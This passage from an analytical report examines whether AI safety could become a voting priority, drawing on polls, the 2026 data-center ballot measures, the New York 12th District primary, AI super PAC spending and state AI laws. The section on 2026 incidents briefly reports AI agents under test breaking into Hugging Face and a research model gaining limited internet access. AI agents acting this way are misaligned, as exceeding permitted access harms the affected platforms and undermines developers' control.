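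In CBS News polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The two polls are almost two years apart, so the accident may not explain the whole drop. Support had not recovered by 1986, when it fell to 34% after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union.

Regulators acted quickly. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licenses for reactors for about a year. It then required better training for operators, changes to control rooms and stronger emergency plans. By the end of 1979, the companies that ran the reactors had set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The accident doesn't account for all of the industry's decline. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before it happened, because costs were rising and demand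 for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

The Three Mile Island accident had little visible effect on who won elections. In 1980, Reagan, a strong supporter of nuclear power, won the presidency and carried Pennsylvania, where the plant is. Barry Commoner, an environmental scientist who ran for president opposing nuclear power, got about 0.3% of the vote. That year, voters in Maine chose by 59% to 41% to keep the state's only nuclear plant open, but voters in Oregon made it much harder to build new ones. In 1982, voters in three counties near Three Mile Island opposed restarting the plant's undamaged reactor by about two to one. The vote was advisory, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the reactor restart in 1985.

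Most Americans had lost nothing in the accident, and a federal agency that already had power over reactors was supplying a remedy. Neither major candidate proposed closing the country's nuclear plants, so frightened voters had no obvious way to express their fear at the polls. A similar accident with AI would probably have less effect on regulation, at least at first, because Congress has not given any agency comparable power over AI models. Voters might then have more to decide, if a candidate proposed creating such an agency.

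### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot."

OpenAI then paused training twice. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause of some training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

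From November 11 to 17, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, a large bank, Apple and a US intelligence agency, and a network failure caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The only known link to AI was indirect, in that organizations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found in their software, and hurried fixes can cause failures.

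The break-in resembles Birkland's focusing events because it was sudden and revealed the possibility of something worse. But it lacked most of what kept abortion on voters' minds:

| Event | Who lost something | Who was responsible | What voters could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of *Roe v. Wade*, 2022 | Women in states that banned abortion | The Court and Republican legislators | Vote on ballot measures or for state officials |
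| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mainly people near the plant, who fled or were frightened | The plant's owners and regulators | Very little outside a few states |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Mainly one company | OpenAI | Support candidates who favored stricter AI rules, where they could identify them |
| Outages, November 2026 | Travelers, workers and customers across the country | No common cause found | Nothing specific to AI |

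California blamed OpenAI for the break-in in a lawsuit filed on November 16, after the midterms. The outages also came too late to influence the elections. Voters who wanted to act on AI in the fall would have had trouble choosing a party, since 39% of adults still trusted neither party on AI in late September, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

The outages worried many people anyway. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reported that 65% of those surveyed on November 20–23 were worried about major cyberattacks on American computer systems, though only 27% were very worried. Such outages can raise concern about AI among people who assume AI caused them. But advocates who blame AI before investigators report their findings risk losing credibility if the cause turns out to be something else.

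### Whether priority rose with concern

The surest way to measure what the break-in did would be to compare the same question, asked by the same pollster, shortly before and shortly after July. The published series come close but don't quite do this:

| Question asked in the same words | Earlier result | Later result | What it can say about July |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the biggest or second-biggest issue (Echelon Insights) | 4%, June 2026 | 4%, July 2026 | Voters may have answered too early to react |
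| Technology could make my job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | A year passed between the surveys |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley University) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | A year passed between the surveys |
| AI will have a negative effect on society (YouGov) | 34%, December 2024 | 40%, spring 2025 | Nothing, since both came long before |

The last two series show that concern was not simply a reaction to the incidents. YouGov found that it was rising more than a year before the break-in. Gallup (2026) found that in 2023, 40% of Americans already thought AI did more harm than good. That share then fell, and the rise in 2026 only brought it back to about the same level.

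After July, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Polls on the speed of AI development can't show whether opinion changed, because they used different questions and samples. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. In September, the figure was 64% of adults in the survey that Labow reported and half of registered voters in a poll described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). The 71% in May also left little room for an increase.

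AI seems to have stayed a low priority for voters. It ranked last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters that Gold described, taken about two months after the break-in. Alex Bores founded the organization that commissioned the poll. He had lost a primary in New York after the AI industry campaigned against him, and he presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable. After the election, AI was also at the bottom of Cygnal's list of what had driven people's votes.

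These polls could have missed a small increase, for example from 4% to 6%, but not one like the 13-point rise in abortion's importance among voters as a whole, unless support for AI safety jumped in July and disappeared by September. The economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey, according to Saad, and each affected far more Americans directly than the break-in did. So the incidents of 2026 are evidence that an alarming event isn't always enough to make AI safety a voting priority. They are weaker evidence about the effect of an event that kills people, since no such event had happened.

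### Job loss as a slower trigger

Job loss could make AI a voting issue even without a single dramatic event, because it would affect people personally and the issue wouldn't fade while people kept losing work. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen to 27%. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked employed Americans specifically about AI. The share who were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their jobs obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

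Many more people expect AI to cost other people their jobs than their own. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), most younger and most older Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Younger people were less likely to expect this, but YouGov found that month that they were more likely than older people to worry about jobs they themselves depended on. That weakens the issue's effect on elections, since younger people vote less.

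Losing work to technology can change votes without producing any policy on technology. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared areas where industry had adopted many robots with areas where it had adopted few. It estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the use of robots hadn't increased in the years before. Areas that lost factory work also differ from other areas in many other ways, so the estimate is uncertain. If it is right, automation helped decide an election whose winner promised tariffs and less immigration and hardly mentioned robots.

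Telling people that automation causes job losses may not change their policy views. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments that informed American workers about automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

People who do blame AI may want remedies that have little to do with safety. Jain's poll found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused the harm people fear. His editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that respondents hadn't thought through the details, such as whether the payment would be $15,000 or $50,000. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which had the most exposure to AI. So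 support for limits appears to grow as people see jobs affected, but limiting where companies may use AI, like setting an age limit on chatbots, wouldn't make any model less dangerous.

People who fear losing their jobs and people who fear losing control of AI might both want companies to slow development. Labow reported that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control a high priority, so a candidate could promise both. If unemployment rose, though, voters would probably judge that candidate on jobs, and testing requirements would be easier to drop in a negotiation. The effect of a jobs crisis would also be hard to see in polls about AI, because many people would name the economy as their top issue.

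### Telling a lasting rise from a spike

After the next serious incident, polls will probably show a jump in concern within days. To judge whether AI safety has become a lasting priority, an observer can do the following:

1. **Establish a baseline.** Average at least three earlier results from one pollster, using a question that makes people choose between issues. If the pollster added AI to the list only after the incident, there is no baseline.
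2. **Check that the rise is larger than chance.** If 4% of 1,000 people choose AI, the next survey of 1,000 would have to find nearly 6% before the difference was statistically significant, and online panels need a larger gap than that.
3. **Measure again after six and twelve months.** By then, most of the news coverage will have ended. If there has been another incident in the meantime, start the count again from that date, since a second spike can look like a plateau.
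4. **Calculate how much of the rise remains.** Divide the later result minus the baseline by the peak minus the baseline.
5. **Compare the result with a rating question.** If fewer people choose AI as their top issue but just as many call it very important, another issue has probably displaced it for now.

For example, suppose that 4% of voters put AI among their top two issues before an incident, 12% do so a month later, and 6% do a year later. Then (6 − 4) ÷ (12 − 4), or 25%, of the rise remains after a year, so most of it was temporary. If the last figure were 10%, 75% would remain. Half is a reasonable but arbitrary cutoff for counting a rise as lasting. Abortion would meet it. The share of voters calling abortion very important to their vote went from 43% to 56% and was 51% two years later, so about 62% of the rise remained. The comparison is imperfect because Pew asked about votes for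 Congress in 2022 and for president in 2024.

Data for such a test are scarce. Our World in Data notes that few surveys have asked Americans the same questions about AI for long, and points to two that YouGov updates twice a year. YouGov asks workers whether they fear automation in one and asks whether robots will surpass human intelligence in the other, so neither measures voting priority. Gallup's yearly question could miss a spike that rose and fell between surveys. The Economist/YouGov poll is more useful because it regularly asks about the most important issue. Its survey of 1,623 citizens on November 20–23 also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, so it could show whether concern and priority move together.

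## What the 2026 elections showed

In 2026 some Americans voted on local ballot measures that dealt only with data centers, and the side against data centers won almost every one. In the midterms, all voters had to choose between candidates, whose views on AI were one consideration alongside their party, record, and positions on prices and the war with Iran. It is hard to identify a candidate who won or lost because of AI, and even harder to identify one who did so because of AI safety.

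### The local votes on data centers

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted 41 local contests about data centers held on November 3. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The other seven were zoning rules, advisory votes, mandatory public votes on large developments, and a requirement that developers seeking certain tax breaks provide financial guarantees.

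Voters also defeated 13 proposals that would have helped developers or expressed support for them. Seven were advisory questions, and four would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The Wilmington city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote. According to Lundry, the developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning.

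Lundry, who built an online tracker for these votes, counted 47 measures in ten states and found that supporters of restrictions won 46. His count differs from Bonatesta's partly because they include different measures. For example, Lundry lists seven moratoriums in Maine, while Bonatesta lists three. Both found that supporters of restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Few of the votes were close. The side for restrictions got about 77% in the median contest and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes in all 47. Its average share depended on what the measure asked:

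| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| General rules that never mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Bond from developers who want a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

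Voters supported general rules much less than they supported stopping a specific building. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% voted to require a public vote on large developments. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, zoning was the only way for residents to get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant, and 53% of 627 voters supported it. In Harwood, where 430 people voted, about three-quarters turned down a rule under which large industrial projects would have needed an independent review and a public hearing to win the town's approval.

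The Harwood rule is the measure most like an AI safety law, since it would have required an outside check before a company could go ahead. It is weak evidence of how people would vote on testing AI models, because the town is tiny and the rule covered every kind of large industry. Still, it is a reason to be careful about assuming that anger at data centers would lead people to support a testing requirement, which is a procedure like the Harwood rule.

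Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the webinar that Mills covered, said there wasn't much of a difference between the parties in the places that restricted data centers. He gave no figures, but the votes in the two largest places in Lundry's account fit his description. Morgan County, a Republican area in rural Illinois, voted 88% for restrictions, and Alhambra, a Democratic city outside Los Angeles, voted 83% to lock in its ban, with some ballots still uncounted.

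### Why a ballot measure is an easier test

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others. In late October, only 3% of registered voters named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, but everyone in Wilmington could vote on the rezoning, including people who cared more about other issues. They could vote against the data center and still vote for their usual party.

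When a ballot puts a question directly to voters, the share who prioritize the issue drops out of the vote formula, because nobody has to rank it above anything else. Nearly all voters know they have a choice, since the ballot states the question, and nobody has to switch parties. To get the same votes, a candidate who opposed data centers would have needed voters who prioritized the issue, knew they had a choice on it, and were willing to switch parties if necessary.

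Data centers bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue, as Trapnell (2026) points out in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, so opposing one can mean a real loss, unlike supporting the nuclear freeze in 1982. But Wilmington's developer had apparently already gone, so people who voted against the rezoning gave up little. The same was true in Monterey Park, a California city that approved a ban in June by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The developer there had withdrawn in March and said it wouldn't take part in the campaign, and the ban had no formal opposition, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government.

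The places that voted might also have been unusually opposed to data centers. Wilmington's measures reached the ballot because angry residents collected signatures, and towns that welcomed a data center had no reason to hold a vote. That probably matters less than it seems, because 76% of voters nationally opposed a data center in their community in the NBC and CBS exit polls, about the same as the median of 77% in Lundry's count.

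### Bills, water, land and distrust

These measures would not change which AI models a company may build or how it must test them. People opposed data centers mostly for local reasons. Trapnell lists worries about water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the power grid. In Monterey Park, residents said the proposed data center would cause noise and air pollution and raise electricity rates. Lundry reports a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters thought a data center built near them would raise power bills.

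Many households were already struggling with those bills. Lundry cites Consumer Reports, which found that about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electric bill had gone up. One in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay their electric bill. He concludes that the 2026 election was about the cost of living, and that a data center was the one part of it people could see and vote against.

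Distrust also played a part. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that people in rural Texas counties had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. (Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion.)

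Persily argued that wider anxiety about AI also influenced how people saw data centers. Brent Buchanan, the pollster who found AI last among the things that drove votes, described focus groups in which people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo said the voters he heard from felt that the world was slipping out of their control, rather than anger about any one thing AI was doing.

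A skilled campaign might connect people's fear of losing control of their own lives to the separate fear that humans will lose control of an AI system. Buchanan also found that when voters were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Advocates of AI safety could use that distrust, but the ballot measures don't show whether they would succeed, because none asked voters to approve a safety rule.

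### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

The race most directly about AI safety was the June 23 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety requirements for companies developing the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, made him its main target.

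Groups that support AI regulation then came to his defense, with more than twice as much money. Published totals range from about $18 million to $27 million, mostly because they count different groups or different dates:

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | More than $10 million | $7.6 million | About $18 million | Spending reported by June 17, without a further pledge of $3.5 million |
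| AInauten News | $19.26 million | $8.15 million | $27.41 million | All the AI-related groups |
| Stan | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | About $23 million | Only Leading the Future and its rival, Public First |
| Sledge | Not given | Not given | $21.3 million | Only the same two networks |

*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), published six days before the vote, gives the lowest and earliest total. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (AInauten News), a summary of an article in The Verge, gives the highest, which includes every pro-Bores group with ties to AI money.

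The best short summary is that groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores and $8 million opposing him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, attributes about $15 million of the support to Public First, which leaves about $4 million from other groups. Most of that $4 million probably came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, who had pledged $3.5 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a total for the two networks about $2 million below Stan's, perhaps because he counted only what they spent directly on the race.

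The totals exclude $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to support Micah Lasher, another state legislator, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). If Bloomberg's money is added to the spending against Bores, about $18 million favored Lasher and $19 million favored Bores.

Lasher won with 39.1% to 35% for Bores. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third.

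Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and pledged to pursue the same regulation as Bores.

### Three explanations for the result

Leading the Future set out to stop Bores, and he lost, but the timing and the totals make it doubtful that its money was the reason. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Lasher was the favorite, had the support of party leaders and was seen as a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring representative, so he could easily have won without the industry's help.

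The money may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to legislators that the industry will attack them if they lead a push for regulation without its input, and that the other side will defend them. Bores had warned that the attacks would scare off other lawmakers. Nobody can count the bills that legislators quietly decided not to introduce, but at least one legislator, Doug Fiefia of Utah, didn't back down. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the industry's money and won a Republican state Senate contest the same week.

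A second explanation is that the attacks helped Bores and drew attention to AI as an issue. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Calvin credits the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Bores did finish well ahead of better-known candidates, including Schlossberg and the lawyer George Conway.

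But both men want other politicians to believe that challenging the industry is safe. The pro-Bores groups also spent their $19 million after the attacks began, so his rise may have come from their advertising. Their help also opened him to criticism. In a June debate that Fortune (2026) covered, Lasher said Bores was telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company's money while Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were paying to elect him. The attention didn't noticeably change voters' priorities either. In a national poll that Bores's own organization commissioned in September, AI came last of 13 issues.

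The third explanation, which fits the evidence best, is that the candidates differed little on AI safety. A voter who cared only about that issue might have preferred Bores because he had written the law and faced opposition for it. But choosing Lasher didn't mean giving up on AI rules, so voters who cared about AI safety could still decide based on experience, endorsements or other factors, such as Bores's past job at the data company Palantir.

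Bores lost by 4.1 points, so he would have needed about 2.1% of all voters to switch to him from Lasher. In the earlier example, which applied the vote formula to a primary, 0.9% of voters switched over AI safety, assuming that half the voters who cared knew the candidates differed. In Manhattan the candidates mostly agreed on AI safety, so the share willing to switch was probably smaller, despite all the advertising.

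The primary therefore can't show whether voters would reject a candidate who opposed AI safety rules, because neither leading candidate did. It does suggest that supporting such rules isn't a handicap in a Democratic primary, even with the industry spending $8 million against the candidate who wrote them. The seat still went to a co-sponsor of the law the industry was fighting.

Data centers also came up in a Republican House primary in Utah that month. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, tried to make Representative Blake Moore's position on a proposed data center a central issue. Moore didn't oppose the project outright but said local communities should have a say over water and other resources. He won the primary. As in New York, the incumbent's partial agreement with the challenger made it harder for voters to choose between them on the issue.

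### The two AI super PAC networks

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone, but that the industry's biggest spending might still come.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Stan reports that its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. In April the network said that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), which used federal filings, put the figure at more than $75 million. The group's own total may include pledges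 and money that those filings don't cover.

Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. In February, Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to block state rules without adequate federal safeguards. Sledge notes that Anthropic didn't allow the nonprofit to spend the company's donations on elections.

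Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and both say they support regulation. Leading the Future's official objection to Bores was that Congress should take the lead. A co-founder, Josh Vlasto, said after the New York primary that the group would keep backing candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." A voter who saw ads from both sides would have had trouble telling the networks apart on policy.

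Many of the ads weren't about AI. Before Texas's March primary, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on a commercial for Chris Gober, a House candidate, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The commercial called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI directly. Gober won the nomination. His win is a success for the network if he votes its way in Congress, but it doesn't show what Texas Republicans think of AI rules.

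### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to figures Stan cites from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. The remaining $28 million or so went to the general election or came from other AI groups.

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. By October 26, it had spent $7.4 million of that and still had $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending through late October had gone to contested general election races.

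People who study campaign finance said the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But spending on safe seats is also a cheap way to win allies in the next Congress, and a group with only that goal would have spent its money the same way.

The largest exception was the South Carolina Senate race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, nearly half of the network's general election total, to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump carried by about 18 points in 2024.

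That $4.8 million is hard to reconcile with Sledge's 5%. The two networks had spent at least $58 million by late October, and 5% of that is about $3 million. Either much of the South Carolina money came in the last week of the campaign, or the seat wasn't classed as contested in the race ratings he used.

Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support from the AI industry, but the result doesn't show whether the money helped her, hurt her or made no difference. Andrews was running in a strong year for Democrats, and there is no similar race without AI money to compare with this one. The nickname tied Graham to data centers, so the attack was on the same subject as the ballot measures rather than on AI safety.

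### Why win rates mislead

Political groups like to report how many of their candidates won. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, claimed after the midterms that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were:

| Races | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
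|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All of them | 84 of 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's overall win rate was high because its candidates were expected to win four-fifths of their races. A super PAC could reach 100% by spending a dollar on every representative in a safe seat. White describes backing likely winners as a deliberate strategy to reward politicians loyal to the industry and improve the group's record.

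Even Fairshake's 56% win rate in competitive races doesn't show that its money helped. If all 18 races had been toss-ups and the money had done nothing, Fairshake would still have won ten or more of them about 41% of the time. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

The same caution applies to the industry's losses. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. Fairshake also backed two other Republicans who lost competitive general election races, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin. A group that spends heavily on Republicans will have a poor record in a year when Republicans lose nearly everywhere, even if its advertising changes some votes.

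So a claim that AI money won or lost the midterms should come with answers to a few questions:

1. How did forecasters rate each race before the group spent anything? White's tracker counts a race as competitive if it was rated a toss-up or leaning toward one party.
2. How much of the money, rather than how many of the races, was on the winning side?
3. Did the candidate do better than others from the same party in similar places?
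4. Did the ads mention AI?

### A national swing toward Democrats

Democrats gained ground almost everywhere in 2026. By November 5, Bonatesta reported, they had added a net 262 seats in state legislatures and gained members in 54 chambers, while Republicans had gained members in none. Local disputes over data centers can't explain a shift that broad, and the shift makes the influence of any smaller issue hard to see.

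Suppose a Republican won a House district by 6 points in 2024 and the country then moved 10 points toward Democrats. If nothing else changed, the Democrat would win by 4. If she campaigns on AI and wins by 5, that leaves only 1 point to be explained by AI, the quality of the candidates, money and local news combined. A reporter who sees a seat change hands after a campaign about data centers could easily credit data centers with the whole 11-point swing.

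The Ohio Senate race is the strongest case for data centers as a deciding issue. Brown ran ads calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," and in August a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll from October in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Brown won by about 5 points.

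But Brown had lost his seat in 2024 by less than 4 points, so the margin moved about 9 points toward him. Republicans won the national House vote by nearly 3 points in 2024, and Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had Democrats ahead by 12, a swing of about 15. House polls are an imperfect guide to a Senate race, and Brown had been the incumbent in 2024, but the national swing was large enough to explain his win without any effect from data centers. Democrats also won Ohio's governor's race, which suggests that voters were moving toward the party and not only toward Brown.

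The memo is better evidence about politicians than about voters. If Republican strategists believed that data centers were causing Husted to lose, they and their candidates would have adjusted whether or not that was true.

In Texas, Democrats at every level of the ballot campaigned against data centers. Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling on him to halt new projects, and James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the data center tax break. Because so many Democrats took this position, it is hard to find similar candidates who didn't and compare their results.

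Commentators disagreed about how much data centers mattered. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) treated hatred of data centers as the election's main message, and Chow said anger over them helped elect some Democrats. Lundry thought data centers were a real issue but far from the main one. His view fits better with the NBC exit poll, where at least four other subjects ranked higher.

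The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters, also suggests that AI did not drive the results. Young voters were less likely to back House Republicans than they had been to support Trump in 2024, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Young people are the least worried about AI of any age group, so fear of it probably didn't cause the shift.

Comparing Republicans with each other comes closer to isolating the effect of AI policy. Public First backed some Republicans who favored stronger safeguards, and Leading the Future backed others who favored lighter rules. If voters had been choosing on AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better. According to Stan, most Republicans backed by either network lost in Fortune's tally of the closest races. There were few races, and many voters probably didn't know where the candidates stood on AI, but the results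 give no sign that Republicans' positions on AI protected them from the swing against their party.

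## Turning public concern into legislation

In 2025, California and New York both enacted laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, though few voters ranked AI among their priorities. Legislators can therefore act on a public concern even if it decides few votes. But both laws were much weaker than the earlier bills, and Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026.

### Why legislators might act on a low priority

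*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compares state laws with estimates of public support for 39 policies in every state. States with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that got more news coverage. Legislators probably know more about public opinion on prominent issues and expect voters to notice what they do.

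R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also worry about voters who aren't paying attention yet, because an opponent or a journalist could stir them up later. That works best when voters notice a harm, can connect it to something the government did or failed to do, and can find out how their representative voted.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a House member is deciding whether to vote for a bill that requires safety tests. She thinks there is a 2% chance that an AI disaster will make her vote famous before the next election, and that she would then lose 5 points for having voted no. Her expected loss from voting no is 0.1 points. She also thinks that if she votes yes, there is a 25% chance that industry advertising will lose her 1 point, an expected loss of 0.25 points. So she votes no. If an alarming incident raises her 2% estimate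 to 10%, the expected loss from voting no becomes 0.5 points, and she votes yes, even though no voter has yet changed priorities.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why the public often loses to business. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted when the public ignored the subject, because legislators relied on the managers' expertise and had little to gain by opposing them. That advantage shrank when the public started paying attention.

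Lax and Phillips's findings suggest that AI laws will get stronger as media coverage grows. Arnold's argument implies that legislators will support AI safety when a vote is public and easy to explain. Culpepper's implies that companies will get the details they want, even when a safety bill passes.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe.

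The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode and an economic justice group sponsored the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA later supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and so did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly to meet requests from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to the government, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

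In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and he didn't mention public opinion. Term limits kept him from running for governor again, so angry California voters could do little to him, and an ordinary voter would have had trouble tracing any harm to the veto. The bill got national news coverage, so this wasn't quiet politics, but most people who followed it closely worked in technology or politics, and both groups included powerful opponents.

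### Two weaker laws in 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

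Wiener left the shutdown requirement, the audits and the liability for catastrophes out of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed certain federal or European agreements as complying with the bill.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the industry lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, and she signed it in December. The final version drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It does require companies to report incidents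 within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and it creates an office to oversee the companies.

The sponsors cited polls in which most New Yorkers supported the bill, but they didn't cite how many would base their vote on it. That support didn't protect the bill's strongest provisions.

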